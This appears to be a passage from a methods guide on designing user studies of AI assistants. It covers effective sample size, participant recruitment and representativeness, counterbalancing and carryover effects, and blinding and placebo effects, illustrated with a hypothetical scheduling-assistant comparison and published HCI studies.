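The scheduling team cannot solve its problem simply by counting drafts instead of people, even though it has 240 drafts per assistant. The *unit of analysis* is what a study counts as one independent observation, and one participant's results on different drafts are not independent. A careful participant catches mistakes on most trials and a hurried one misses them on most, so after a few trials from the same person, each further trial adds less information.

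The loss is easy to calculate. Let k people complete m trials each, and let r be the correlation between two trials by the same person. If single trials have variance σ², the average of one person's m trials has variance σ²(1 + (m − 1)r)/m, and averaging over k people divides that by k. The same precision would come from this number of independent observations, known as the effective sample size:

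effective sample size = km / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Five people with 100 trials each produce 500 trials. If trials from the same person have a weak correlation of r = 0.1, the effective sample size is 500/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 46. At r = 0.3 it falls to 16. Adding more trials per person hardly helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed k/r, where k is the number of people. For five people at r = 0.1, that limit is 50. The team's 240 drafts would have an effective sample size of about 83 at r = 0.1.

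An analyst who treats the 500 trials as independent will report a standard error 3.3 times too small. If two such groups of five people used equally good systems, the analyst's test would give a false positive in about 55% of studies instead of the intended 5%. Even after correcting the effective sample size to 46, the analyst needs a wider confidence interval than 46 people would give, because only five people are available to estimate how much people differ.

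#### When each person tries both systems

This formula applies to averages and to comparisons between separate groups. In a within-subjects design, differences in people's general carefulness cancel out, but the effect itself can still vary from person to person. For example, the newer assistant may help some people a great deal and hinder others.

Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of τ across people, single trials have random noise with standard deviation σ, and each of k people completes m trials per condition. The variance of the average difference between conditions is then τ²/k + 2σ²/(km). Extra trials per person shrink only the second term. With five people, 50 trials per condition, σ = 1 and τ = 0.3, the standard error is 0.16. Ten times as many trials would lower it only to 0.14, but recruiting five more people would lower it to 0.11. If the effect were the same for everyone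 (τ = 0), the original standard error would be 0.09, and five people would provide nearly as much information as a hundred people completing the same total number of trials.

#### Mixed models

A *mixed model* estimates these sources of variation together. It treats the condition as a fixed effect, because the researcher wants to know about these particular systems, and people as a random effect, because they are a sample from a larger population. A random intercept lets people differ in their general level, and a random slope lets them differ in how much the condition affects them. A within-subjects analysis with only random intercepts leaves out τ, so its confidence intervals are too narrow whenever the effect varies across people.

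Questions need the same treatment if the researcher wants to generalize beyond them. The debate study on scientific and technological discoveries used ten questions, and recruiting more people would not have shown how debate works on other questions. *Explanation Navigator*, which tested whether a chatbot could correct people's misreadings of AI explanations, gave random intercepts to both its 320 participants and its assessment questions. Each person saw only one condition, so the model could not have estimated how the effect varied between people. But the effect could also have varied between questions, which random intercepts alone do not capture.

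METR's trial with 16 experienced developers included 246 tasks. That was enough tasks to estimate how AI affected those 16 people, but a claim about experienced developers in general depends much more on the number of developers than on the number of tasks.

### How many participants researchers recruit

The best-known figures on sample size predate the current wave of AI. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, examined every paper from the 2014 meeting of CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. Among the 560 studies that reported a sample size, the most common size was 12, the median was 18, and 70% had fewer than 30 participants. In-person experiments with a within-subjects design averaged 17 participants. Caine reports that such an experiment has a power of 0.49 to detect a large effect, but that figure matches the power for a medium effect (d = 0.5).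 For a large effect (d = 0.8), power would be about 0.87. The typical in-person within-subjects experiment could therefore detect large effects but had only about an even chance of detecting medium ones.

Samples at CHI have grown since. Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, used a language model to extract statistics from papers published between 2019 and 2023. In the 599 papers with usable effect sizes, the median sample was 50 for between-subjects designs and 28.5 for within-subjects designs. A study that splits 50 people into two equal groups still has only 41% power to detect d = 0.5. A study in which 28 people try both conditions has 72% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation of the paired differences. Paskov and colleagues found a median of 110 for uplift studies, a little short of the 128 needed with two groups.

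Ortloff and colleagues also divided the published effects into thirds and used the median of each as the field's benchmark for a small, medium or large effect. For between-subjects designs these were d = 0.22, 0.44 and 1.09, so the benchmark for a large effect at CHI is higher than Cohen's. Smaller samples tended to report larger effects, with correlations of −0.29 for between-subjects designs and −0.24 for within-subjects designs. This would be expected if small studies were published mainly when they found an effect, though researchers may also have recruited fewer people because they rightly expected a large effect. Ortloff and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are probably inflated and advise adding a buffer when planning a study with them. They also cite an earlier count in which only 5 of 519 experimental CHI papers had used a power analysis.

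Research on explainable AI, which tries to give people understandable reasons for a system's output, has a similar record. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman reviewed 220 papers with user studies from 2012 to mid-2022. Of these, 88.2% gave no reason for their sample size, and 88.1% of the 126 purely quantitative ones reported no power analysis. Yet 68.2% of all the papers drew conclusions about users or people in general. Peters and Carman classified a paper as overgeneralizing if it contained even one sweeping sentence, whether or not it qualified the claim elsewhere, so this figure reflects how researchers write more than what they believe.

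Studies of systems built on large language models were no larger. In *SPHERE*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 papers that introduced such systems, published from 2022 to 2024 at CHI and language processing conferences. Only five had more than 30 participants. Even 30 has little justification as a sample size. *Meaningful Associations Redux* traces its popularity to vague origins, possibly including what fitted on a page of statistical tables, and notes that 30 people per group give a power of just 0.48 to detect a medium effect.

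Sample size varies with the research method, which a single average conceals. In *Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments*, Sergeyuk, Zakharov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 studies of AI coding tools. The median sample was 16 people for interviews and 507 for surveys, while most experiments had between 17 and 214.

Some researchers cite such norms to justify their sample size. Gong and colleagues, who asked 100 people to rank replies from different versions of a model, noted that this was well above the CHI average. They also had a stronger justification, a power analysis showing that they needed 37 people in one group and 30 in the other to detect a weak agreement of W = 0.10. Each group had 50. Caine warned that common practice alone is a poor guide, because a sample size can be widely used without being appropriate.

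### What a small sample can support

Caine also gives one of the fullest defences of small studies. Each added participant increases a study's value, but by a diminishing amount, so there is no sample size at which a study becomes valid. Reviewers often reject a paper because its sample is "too small", but a sample can only be too small for a particular purpose, such as detecting a difference of half a point. A reviewer who cannot name that purpose may simply dislike the paper. Small studies are also cheap and may deliver more scientific value per dollar.

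Small samples are easiest to justify in formative usability work, which aims to find faults while developers can still fix them. Experts recommend from about four to about ten participants. If a fault affects a proportion p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants encounters it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Five participants have an 83% chance of exposing a fault that affects 30% of users, but only a 23% chance of exposing one that affects 5%. One participant who cannot find the button to reject a draft is enough to show that the problem exists, but an absence of complaints is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. If none of twelve participants has a problem, up to 22% of users could still have it, at the usual 95% confidence level. This matters in safety research, where researchers often want to show that something bad does not happen.

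Interview studies instead aim to learn how people think about a system and why they act as they do. Researchers stop when further interviews bring nothing new, which is known as saturation. Ma and colleagues observe that such work aims at a deeper understanding of behaviour and may not need to generalize. Sixteen interviews can show that some office workers accept flawed drafts because correcting them takes too long, but not that most do, or that one assistant causes this more often than another. Researchers who defend a small sample on these grounds also need to say how they decided to stop, yet none of the 27 purely qualitative papers that Peters and Carman reviewed justified its sample size.

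In a third tradition, researchers measure a few people very thoroughly. Vision researchers, for instance, may collect thousands of trials from each of a handful of observers, because they treat each person as a separate experiment and each further person as a replication. If an effect appears clearly in five out of five people, this supports the claim that it exists and is common. If only half the population had the effect, all five people would have it in just 3% of random samples. This approach works well for basic perception, where people resemble each other, and less well for trust or reliance, where they differ a great deal. Five people also give a poor estimate of the average effect, as the formula with τ shows.

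Sometimes few suitable people exist, or each costs a great deal. In these cases, Caine advises reporting the number that a power analysis recommends, the number recruited, and the constraint that explains the gap. A first study of a new method, such as the sandwiching experiment with its ten participants, can still show that people can use the method. Novelty is a weaker excuse for skipping the power analysis, because researchers can decide how large an effect would matter even without the earlier data they often say they lack.

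None of these defences covers the most common use of small samples found in the surveys above, which is to compare two systems and claim that one is better. Studies that make this claim need an ordinary power calculation.

### Who takes part

More participants make an estimate more precise, but only for the kind of people who took part. For example, the newer scheduling assistant might be a full point better for people with a technical background and no better for everyone else. If 20% of office workers have such a background, the true average advantage is 0.2 points. A sample that is 90% technical will give an estimate of about 0.9, whether the team recruits 40 people or 4,000.

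Student samples are common because researchers recruit the people nearest to them. All of *MAESTRO*'s participants were students at the researchers' own university. In *AI Washing*, all 28 participants were students, and 96.4% came from fields close to science and engineering. Technical background is known to change how people respond to AI explanations, yet Peters and Carman found that 70.4% of 152 studies meant for lay users showed no evidence of asking participants about it.

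Recruitment platforms reach people beyond the campus, but their samples are selective in other ways. *Partnering with Generative AI* admitted only British participants with English as their first language, at least 50 previous submissions and an approval rate of 98% or more. Such rules improve data quality but also produce a sample of practised survey-takers. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 94.1% of participants had at least moderate trust in AI beforehand, so its results on how easily AI changes people's minds may not hold for sceptics. *Explanation Navigator* recruited a quite different sample from the same platform, with 71% reporting less than moderate familiarity with AI, so researchers cannot assume they know what kind of sample a platform will provide.

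Experts are even scarcer. Of the 13 language-processing papers with user evaluations that Ma and colleagues reviewed, three had participants who were experts in the relevant field, while others used crowdworkers and students or did not describe their participants. Few crowdworkers can tell whether a medical answer is correct, although they can judge whether it is clear.

*How WEIRD is CHI?* (Linxen, Sturm and colleagues, 2021) examined 2,768 papers from 2016 to 2020 and found that 73% of the findings came from Western samples, which represent less than 12% of the world's population. There were 102 countries with no participants in any study. Only about a third of the papers described their participants' education, and in those around 70% of participants had been to college. Linxen and colleagues acknowledge that classifying samples by country is coarse, because people within a country also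 differ. The geographic gap is still serious for alignment research, because a sample from two or three countries doesn't show whether a system is aligned with the values of people elsewhere.

Random assignment works even in a convenience sample, so a comparison among students can still show that one assistant caused better results than another for those students. The effect will carry over to other people if it varies little from person to person. This is probably true of effects on reaction times to a flashing light, but probably not of effects on ratings of how well an assistant understands one's values. Researchers need to explain why they expect a similar effect elsewhere, or limit their conclusion to people like the participants.

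The scheduling team's claim was about office workers planning their week, so it should recruit office workers. Forty of them, with real calendars and different jobs, would test the claim better than 400 computer science students, even though the larger study would have a narrower confidence interval. If the team expects the assistant to help technical staff more than others, it should recruit enough of both groups to compare them. Estimating the difference between two effects takes considerably more people than estimating either effect alone.

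## Setting the order of conditions and accounting for practice

Suppose the scheduling team recruits 40 office workers and again has each of them use both assistants, which requires fewer people than separate groups would. The team must then decide who uses which assistant first. In the original study, everyone started with the older assistant, so any change in the participants between the two halves made the newer one look better or worse.

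### What changes over many trials

A *practice effect* is a change in performance caused by having done the task before, and it can be large. In *One Body, Two Minds* (2026), people worked with a robotic hand that shared control with them. They needed 306 seconds on average in the first trial and 235 in the third, a fall of 23%. The researchers varied the order of three versions of the hand's software, so the improvement came from the users. More than three quarters of the improvement came between the first and second trials. With an AI assistant, people learn where the buttons are, how to phrase a request and which mistakes to look for.

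Fatigue can have the opposite effect to practice. By trial 35, a tired participant may accept drafts without reading them, which means they catch fewer wrong drafts but finish each trial faster. The same fatigue can therefore make the second assistant look worse on accuracy and better on speed.

Practice and fatigue depend mostly on how much a person has already done, whereas a *contrast effect* depends on what they have seen, because people judge one condition against another. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) describes an experiment by Uri Gneezy in which people judged a car salesman's lie. Of those who read only that the lie cost the buyer $250, 36% called it very unfair. Of those who also read a version in which it cost $1,000, only 18% called the $250 lie very unfair. Similarly, a mediocre assistant may seem excellent to someone who has just used a bad one.

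Contrast is one kind of *carryover effect*, the influence of an earlier condition on behaviour or ratings in a later one. Carryover can also change how well people perform. In the second experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 349 people solved 11 fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and 318 solved them without it. Everyone then solved three more problems alone, and the people who had used GPT-5 persisted less and did worse. The researchers had also given the group without GPT-5 a sidebar, which showed solutions they had already seen, so that the sudden loss of a sidebar could not explain the result.

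### Users who learn while the system stays the same

Practice causes a particular problem when researchers claim that a system adapts to its user. Suppose an assistant updates itself after every correction, and participants accept 60% of its drafts in the first week and 75% in the fourth. The assistant may have learned their preferences, but the participants have also had four weeks to learn how to state their goals in a way it can handle, and either process would produce the same increase.

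In *Co-adaptation in a Handwriting Recognition System*, Cheamanunkul and Freund (2014) separated the effect of practice from the effect of the software's adaptation. They asked 15 people to play at least 20 sessions of a writing game while the software adjusted to each person's handwriting. They measured how much information each person conveyed per unit of time, which reflects both speed and accuracy, and then calculated what the scores would have been if the software had never changed. These calculated scores still rose between the first five sessions and the last five (p = 0.0011), mainly because people wrote faster. The software's adjustments also helped, but their contribution levelled off after about ten sessions. A researcher who looked only at the adaptive version would have credited the software with both gains.

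Cheamanunkul and Freund would have preferred a separate group using a fixed version, since their participants had practised with software that kept changing. Recalculating old data is even less suitable for a conversational assistant, because each reply changes what the user types next. The scheduling team would need to randomly assign some participants to a fixed version and compare how much the two groups improve.

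That comparison shows the overall effect of adaptation, including any change it causes in how people learn, but it does not fully describe how the user adapts. Waggoner (2026) argues in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that when a person and the software that decodes their muscle signals adjust to each other, data on their joint behaviour do not generally reveal the rule by which the person adapts.

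### How practice turns into a false difference

Suppose the two scheduling assistants are equally good. Participants score 60 out of 100 in the first half of the study with either one, and practice raises their scores in the second half.

| Design | Order | Older assistant | Newer assistant | Newer minus older | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, gain of 8 | Older first | 60 | 68 | +8 | **8** |
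| Both orders, equal gains | Older first | 60 | 68 | +8 | |
| | Newer first | 68 | 60 | −8 | **0** |
| Both orders, unequal gains | Older first | 60 | 68 | +8 | |
| | Newer first | 63 | 60 | −3 | **2.5** |

With a fixed order, the team would report an 8-point advantage that does not exist. *Counterbalancing* means varying the order across participants so that each condition appears equally often in each position. Here, half the participants start with each assistant. If both groups gain 8 points from practice, the gain favours a different assistant in each group, so the average effect is (8 − 8)/2 = 0.

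The cancellation fails if people learn more from one assistant than from the other. The older assistant might make so many mistakes that its users learn to check every draft and keep doing so after they switch. People who start with the newer assistant might learn less. If the two groups gain 8 and 3 points, a bias of (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5 points remains, however many people take part.

This is *asymmetric transfer*, which researchers have known about since at least the 1960s. In his teaching slides *Designing Experiments (II)*, Vasilescu (2022) illustrates it with an experiment on two keyboards, one of them more complex and harder to use at first. He concludes that "[c]ounterbalancing only works if the order effects are the same or similar."

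The order of conditions is especially likely to bias studies that compare working with and without AI. If using AI first lowers later unaided performance, as the fraction experiment found, the AI-first group's unaided scores will be too low. Counterbalancing would cancel ordinary practice effects but leave half of this drop in the estimate, making AI look more beneficial than it is.

#### An effect that appears in only one order

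Results split by order are easy to misread. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested a decision aid that tracked the eyes of people commanding a simulated convoy mission and highlighted events they had overlooked. Each of 25 military students was to complete one mission with the aid and one without it, in counterbalanced order. The abstract reports that the aid improved performance, but the improvement was significant only among people who worked without the aid first (p < .001). Those who started with it performed about equally well in both missions (p = .770).

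An ordinary practice effect, equal in both orders, can make it seem that the aid works only for people with experience. If the aid and practice each add 8 points, people who start without the aid will improve by 16 points when they get it, while those who start with it will show no change when they lose it, because the 8 points they gain from practice offset the 8 they lose without the aid. The average of 16 and 0 is 8, the aid's true effect.

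Asymmetric transfer, by contrast, makes the two groups' average scores over both conditions differ. In the last design in the table, people who start with the older assistant average 64 and the others average 61.5. *Within-subjects vs. Between-subjects Designs* (MacKenzie, 2013) therefore recommends testing whether the groups differ overall. In the convoy study they did not differ significantly (p = .543), so equal practice is a reasonable explanation, though 25 people are too few to rule out asymmetry. Jei and colleagues also suggest that familiarity may have helped people use the aid better, and recommend a between-subjects study to check this.

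### Ways to control order and practice

With few conditions, researchers can use every possible order, which is called full counterbalancing. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) compared working without help, with paper instructions and with an AI agent, and randomly assigned each participant to one of the six orders. The number of orders grows quickly, from 24 for four conditions to 40,320 for eight.

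A *Latin square* needs only as many orders as there are conditions. Each condition appears once in every order and once in every position. The simplest one for four conditions is ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. Its weakness is that B comes directly after A in three of the four orders, so B benefits more than the others from whatever people learn in A. A *balanced Latin square* removes this problem:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
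|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Group 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Group 4 | D | A | C | B |

In a balanced Latin square, each condition directly follows every other condition exactly once. For any even number of conditions, labelled alphabetically, MacKenzie's rule starts the first row with A, B, the last letter, C, the second-to-last letter, and so on. Each column then continues alphabetically and returns to A after the last letter. The number of participants should be a multiple of the number of orders. With four orders, for example, 40 participants would give ten per order.

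With an odd number of conditions, a balanced design needs twice as many orders as conditions. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) used six orders for three kinds of task. A balanced square ensures that condition A precedes B as often as B precedes A, but it cannot correct for unequal carryover. If doing A first improves results on B more than the reverse, some bias remains.

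#### Training and separate questions

Training before the first measured trial removes much of the early practice gain. Training to a performance criterion works better than a fixed number of practice trials, because some people learn slowly. Jei and colleagues repeated the training mission until participants had used the main functions and finished with at least 25% of the convoy's health remaining. The scheduling team should let people practise with both assistants, since training on only one would give it an advantage. The results would then apply to trained users and might not hold for first-time users.

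Participants who see the same question twice may remember the answer. *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) used two versions of each task and randomly chose which one each participant would do with the AI system Copilot. To check that the versions were equally hard, the study compared unaided performance on them and found no significant differences. However, with about 21 people in each comparison, it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Randomly assigning versions to conditions protected against unequal difficulty better than this check did.

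In the study of AI agents and paper instructions, each participant completed one task three times, so the researchers analysed first attempts and repeated attempts separately. First attempts form an ordinary between-subjects comparison, without carryover from the other conditions.

#### Breaks and washout periods

A *washout period* is a gap between conditions that allows time for the effects of the first to fade. In drug trials, researchers can base its length on how quickly the drug leaves the blood. List points out that behavioural experiments have no such guide and suggests trying different gaps in a pilot study. With longer gaps, more participants drop out and more outside events could affect the results. A night's rest will relieve fatigue, but a participant who has learned to distrust an assistant's dates will probably still distrust them a week later.

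Some researchers keep a fixed order because the task is tiring. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people worked with a language model on cybersecurity problems. The researchers used both orders for detecting phishing emails but only one for the harder task of detecting intrusions, to avoid fatigue and a high cognitive load. This reasoning is weak, because counterbalancing would not have given any participant more work. A fixed order makes fatigue a bigger problem, since it always affects the same condition. The 2022 sandwiching experiment also used a fixed order.

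#### Order in the analysis

The analysis should include order even when the design is counterbalanced. Suppose 30 of the team's 40 participants start with the older assistant and practice adds 8 points to the second score in both orders. Averaging all 40 differences gives a false effect of (30 × 8 − 10 × 8)/40 = 4 points. The team can avoid this by averaging the differences within each order and then giving the two orders equal weight.

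Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, recommend a regression that does the same thing. It includes the condition, the period (first or second half) and their interaction, and its standard errors allow for repeated measurements from the same person. The regression matters whenever more people drop out of one group than another, even if the groups started out equal.

### The dispute over within-subjects designs

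None of these procedures shows whether carryover is equal in both directions. Ho and Min (2025) argue in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* that researchers often cannot verify this in advance.

Their analysis looks at each half of a study separately. In the first half, people are randomly assigned one assistant and have not used the other, so the comparison is an ordinary between-subjects experiment. In the second half, everyone using the newer assistant has already used the older one, and vice versa, so the data do not show how people would have performed in that half without that experience.

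For the second half to give the right answer as well, three assumptions have to hold:

- Average carryover from the older assistant to the newer one equals average carryover in the other direction.
- The first assistant has not changed people in some other way that affects their later results, such as making them more motivated, unless the analysis accounts for the change.
- Changes over time, including practice, affect performance with both assistants equally.

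The usual estimate is a weighted average of the two halves, so any bias in the second half enters the final result. Ho and Min give the example of a hypothetical opioid painkiller. Patients who take it first suffer withdrawal when they switch to the placebo, and their pain becomes so severe that the drug appears harmful even though it relieves pain.

Researchers can compare the effect in the first half with the effect in the second, but Ho and Min warn against relying on this check because two biases may offset each other, and in a small study chance alone can produce or hide a difference. They prefer to randomise the second half independently of the first, so that some people use the same assistant twice. Researchers can then compare the performance of people who use the same assistant in the second half but used different ones in the first. Ho and Min still do not recommend the design for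 estimating an average effect when separate groups are feasible.

#### List's defence

List takes a more favourable view of within-subjects studies, provided that every participant stays until the end, outcomes do not depend on when researchers measure them, and effects do not persist into the next condition. Whether these assumptions are plausible depends on the kind of study.

List calls a design *stealth* when participants do not notice the conditions. In his study of sports-card dealers, male and female buyers approached the same dealers within a few hours, and the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. List says researchers should always choose a stealth design over separate groups if they can run one. In an *overt* design, such as Gneezy's, participants are aware of both conditions, and carryover is a serious risk. An *epochal* design puts months between conditions, which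 lets effects fade but gives people time to drop out or change their minds. List advises great care with overt and epochal designs.

In most comparisons of AI assistants, participants know that they are using two systems, so List's strongest endorsement does not apply to these comparisons. It would apply if a company switched between two similar versions during people's ordinary work without their noticing.

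List also emphasises that when each person tries both assistants, the team can see whom the newer one helps and whom it hinders. Separate groups cannot provide this information, and an average conceals it. With only one score per condition, though, each person's difference also contains a good deal of chance error, so the team would need repeated trials to use this advantage.

#### How much carryover would change the conclusion

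Liu and Zhang, of Peking University, accept that unequal carryover causes bias and ask how large it must be to overturn a result. They define the *carryover gap* as the difference between the average carryover in the two orders. When the two halves have equal weight, the estimate equals the true effect plus half the gap, so even large carryover causes no bias if it is equal in both orders. In the worked example, the gap is 8 − 3 = 5 and the bias is 2.5.

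They advise against testing for a gap and combining the two halves if the result is not significant, because the test is too weak. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a person's two scores correlate at 0.5. Detecting a 5-point carryover gap with 80% power would take about 380 people, whereas detecting a 5-point difference between the assistants with separate groups would take 128. A study large enough to check the assumption could therefore use separate groups, which don't require it. Choosing the analysis based on the test result also makes confidence intervals misleading. In one simulation based on a real survey experiment, 95% intervals contained the true effect only 43% of the time when the gap was a certain size.

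Their alternative is a sensitivity analysis. Let t be the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The smallest carryover gap that would make a significant result non-significant is

smallest gap = 2 × (1 − 1.96/|t|) × estimated effect

If t is 6, the gap has to be at least 1.35 times the estimated effect. Liu and Zhang applied this to eight papers with significant results. The gaps they estimated averaged 0.35 times the effect, well below the average of 1.17 times the effect needed to overturn the results. They conclude that within-subjects studies usually get the direction of an effect right. They are less confident about its size, and cite a meta-analysis in which designs with repeated measurements found effects about 20% smaller.

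This is reassuring for large survey experiments, but less so for studies of AI systems. Most of the papers Liu and Zhang examined come from social science, where participants often answer questions about their opinions and have little skill to acquire. People who spend 20 trials with an assistant may learn a lot, and what they learn may differ between assistants.

Small studies also have little room for error. In the smallest of the eight papers, with 24 participants, a gap of 0.43 times the effect would have been enough to extend the confidence interval to zero. The estimated gap was larger, at 0.52 times the effect, but in the direction that hides an effect, so correcting for it would have strengthened the result. If the scheduling team's original twelve participants had given the same ratings in a counterbalanced study, a gap of only 0.16 points, about a fifth of the 0.75-point difference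 the team observed, would have extended the interval to zero.

Ho and Min's objection is therefore decisive when a study is small or when readers care about the size of the effect. Liu and Zhang's argument is the stronger one when the effect is many times its standard error and the claim is only about which condition is better.

### When to use separate groups

Separate groups are the better choice when one condition teaches people something they cannot unlearn. For example, participants in an oversight study who discover that a model sometimes argues for false answers will probably be more suspicious of the next model. Separate groups are also better when conditions require conflicting skills, as in MacKenzie's example of typing on two keyboards with different layouts. Researchers should also use them for claims about first-time users, and for ratings of a system that people would normally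 use without comparing it with another.

Researchers comparing work with and without AI should also assign each participant to only one condition, unless they have good reason to think that earlier use of AI does not affect later unaided work. This design requires a larger sample. If the team's 40 office workers used one assistant each, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

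Within-subjects designs suit short trials from which participants learn little, such as choosing the clearer of two answers. They are also sensible when participants are scarce, as experts often are. Some claims require them. For example, people cannot say which of two assistants they would rather keep unless they have tried both.

If in doubt, a team can run both halves and decide beforehand to use the first half for the main analysis. That half remains a valid between-subjects experiment whatever happens later, but it needs enough participants to be useful by itself.

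The scheduling team's central claim is that the newer assistant's first drafts conflict less often with people's stated goals. The team can keep participants' practice and fatigue from favouring either assistant in this comparison by having participants write down all their goals at the start and giving both assistants the same text. Order still matters for anything that depends on participants' reactions, such as the mistakes they catch or the ratings they give.

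### What to report about order

Readers need to know which orders of conditions the researchers used, how they assigned participants to each order, and how many participants completed each one. They also need to know what training participants received, how long the breaks were, and whether the same questions appeared in more than one condition.

A table of the actual condition orders avoids the ambiguity of naming only the design, since two papers can use the same term for different designs. *PLanet* (Bielicke, Berger and colleagues, 2025), which presents a programming language for describing experiments, reports that the American Psychological Association defines a Latin square differently from Ronald Fisher, the statistician who pioneered its use in experiments. *PLanet* also gives an example of an ordering choice that is easy to overlook. In a study of a language for formatting mathematical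 formulas, participants always created formulas before they edited them, and the paper reporting the study did not explain why.

Zhou and colleagues describe their design in useful detail. They tested whether people supervising an AI agent work faster if they check its work at intermediate points or only at the end. Each of 48 participants tried both methods on three kinds of task. The researchers balanced the order of the tasks and of the methods, used different content in each trial, and began with a tutorial. Checking at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.5%. But the agent's error occurred at the same point in both trials of each pair, so people may have known where to look the second time. The main results average over both orders, so readers cannot tell whether any such knowledge helped one method more than the other.

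Researchers should report the average for each condition in each position, along with the standard deviations and the number of people in each order. A study with two conditions has only four such averages. In the worked example with unequal gains, both assistants would average 60 in the first half, while in the second half the newer one would average 68 and the older one 63. Readers can see from these averages that the assistants did equally well before anyone switched, and that the whole 2.5-point effect comes from the second half.

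Researchers should also say that a non-significant test of order is only weak evidence that order had no effect. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of a tool for supervising several AI coding agents at once, compared 16 participants' ratings from their first and second sessions and found no significant differences, but adds that "the small sample does not rule out learning or carryover effects". This caution is justified, since 16 people give 80% power only for differences of about 0.75 standard deviations or more. Comparing first and second sessions also detects only changes that both orders share. To look for unequal carryover, researchers have to compare people who started with one condition to those who started with the other.

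## Keeping participants and raters unaware of the condition

Counterbalancing cannot remove the effect of calling one assistant "new". Even if half of the scheduling team's 40 participants start with each assistant, the newer one carries its label in both positions, so any advantage from the label remains after averaging. The remedy is blinding, and not only for participants. The experimenter, the rater who scores the drafts and the analyst can each distort the comparison if they know which assistant they are dealing with.

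### How knowledge of the condition reaches the result

A participant who expects the newer assistant to be better may overlook an awkward draft, which is an expectancy effect. Another may notice the awkwardness but rate the draft kindly to please the researcher. Psychologists call the features of a study that reveal its hypothesis *demand characteristics*. Most participants who notice them try to help confirm the hypothesis, though a few who resent the researcher try to undermine it. Researchers cannot tell from the ratings alone whether a high score came from expectation or politeness.

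Experimenters can give unequal help without meaning to. Suppose four of each assistant's 20 drafts are wrong. If the experimenter asks each participant "Are you sure about Thursday?" once during the newer assistant's trials and never during the older one's, each participant may catch one more of the newer assistant's four wrong drafts, which would raise its catch rate by 25 percentage points.

Raters have the most influence over borderline cases. Suppose each assistant writes 240 drafts, of which 36 clearly break a goal and 24 are debatable. A blinded rater who fails half of each assistant's debatable drafts will find 48 failures for each, or 20%. A rater who knows which assistant wrote each draft and hopes the newer one will do better might fail 18 of the older one's debatable drafts and only six of the newer one's. That bias alone would produce failure rates of 22.5% for the older assistant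 and 17.5% for the newer one.

An analyst's hopes for a study can also influence whose data they exclude. In the original study, only participants 7 and 12 rated the older assistant higher. If they had also finished quickly, an analyst could plausibly call them careless, and excluding them would raise the average difference from 0.75 points to 1.10. An analyst who hoped for a larger difference might look less closely at quick participants who preferred the newer assistant.

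### Participants who favour the interviewer's system

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *Yours is Better!*, measured how strongly people favour a system they think the interviewer built. They showed 200 men in Bangalore, half of them university students and half auto rickshaw drivers, the same 21-second video on two identical phones. The interviewer said that one phone used "my new player" and asked which video looked better, or whether they looked the same. Of the 200 men, 103 chose the interviewer's phone, 41 chose the other and 56 saw no difference.

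The preference for the interviewer's phone was strongest, at five to one, when a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator. But it did not require a gap in status, since university students interviewed by graduate students still favoured the interviewer's phone by 49 votes to 25.

In a second experiment, the interviewer's video was visibly worse, with much lower resolution and half the frame rate. Each row below shows the answers of 50 men.

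| Participants and interviewer | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no link to either video | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students, foreign interviewer linked to the worse video | 10 | 38 | 2 |
| Drivers, no link to either video | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers, local interviewer linked to the worse video | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers, foreign interviewer linked to the worse video | 27 | 19 | 4 |

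If only the foreign interviewer had questioned the drivers, a researcher could have concluded that the drivers preferred the worse video. The difference between the two interviewers' results was barely significant (p = 0.049), and the translator's presence may explain some of it.

Participants also gave detailed reasons for their choices. One student said that one video had a better frame rate, although the two videos were identical. Dell and colleagues conclude that many participants sincerely believed what they said, so a thoughtful comment in an interview does not prove that the system deserves it. However, the phrase "my new player" combines two influences, since participants may have favoured the phone because it was the interviewer's or because it was new.

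### Telling people that an AI is helping

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) asked participants to unscramble letters to form words. The researchers told some of them that an adaptive AI was adjusting the difficulty to help them, but there was no AI and the puzzles never adapted to anyone.

The first experiment recruited 369 people online and analysed data from 255, split into three groups. One group expected no help. Another believed the puzzles got easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. The third believed an AI was reading their heart rate and facial expressions through their webcam, which was switched on but recorded nothing. Everyone knew about all three versions and which one they had. They predicted how well they would do compared with the other groups, solved 20 puzzles and then rated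 their performance.

The second experiment recruited 100 people, and its analysis included 75. Each person solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, in counterbalanced order.

| Comparison with no AI | Expected performance | Self-rated performance afterwards | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, adapts to errors | Higher (p = 0.001) | Higher (p = 0.022) | 71.1% against 70.6% |
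| Experiment 1, webcam AI | No significant difference (p = 0.086) | No significant difference (p = 0.673) | 67.6% against 70.6% |
| Experiment 2, webcam AI | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.001) | 61.2% against 60.8% |

Neither the number of puzzles solved nor perceived workload differed significantly in either experiment. In the second experiment, people expected to solve 24.4 of the 40 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, and they still believed in the AI after 40 puzzles in which it did nothing.

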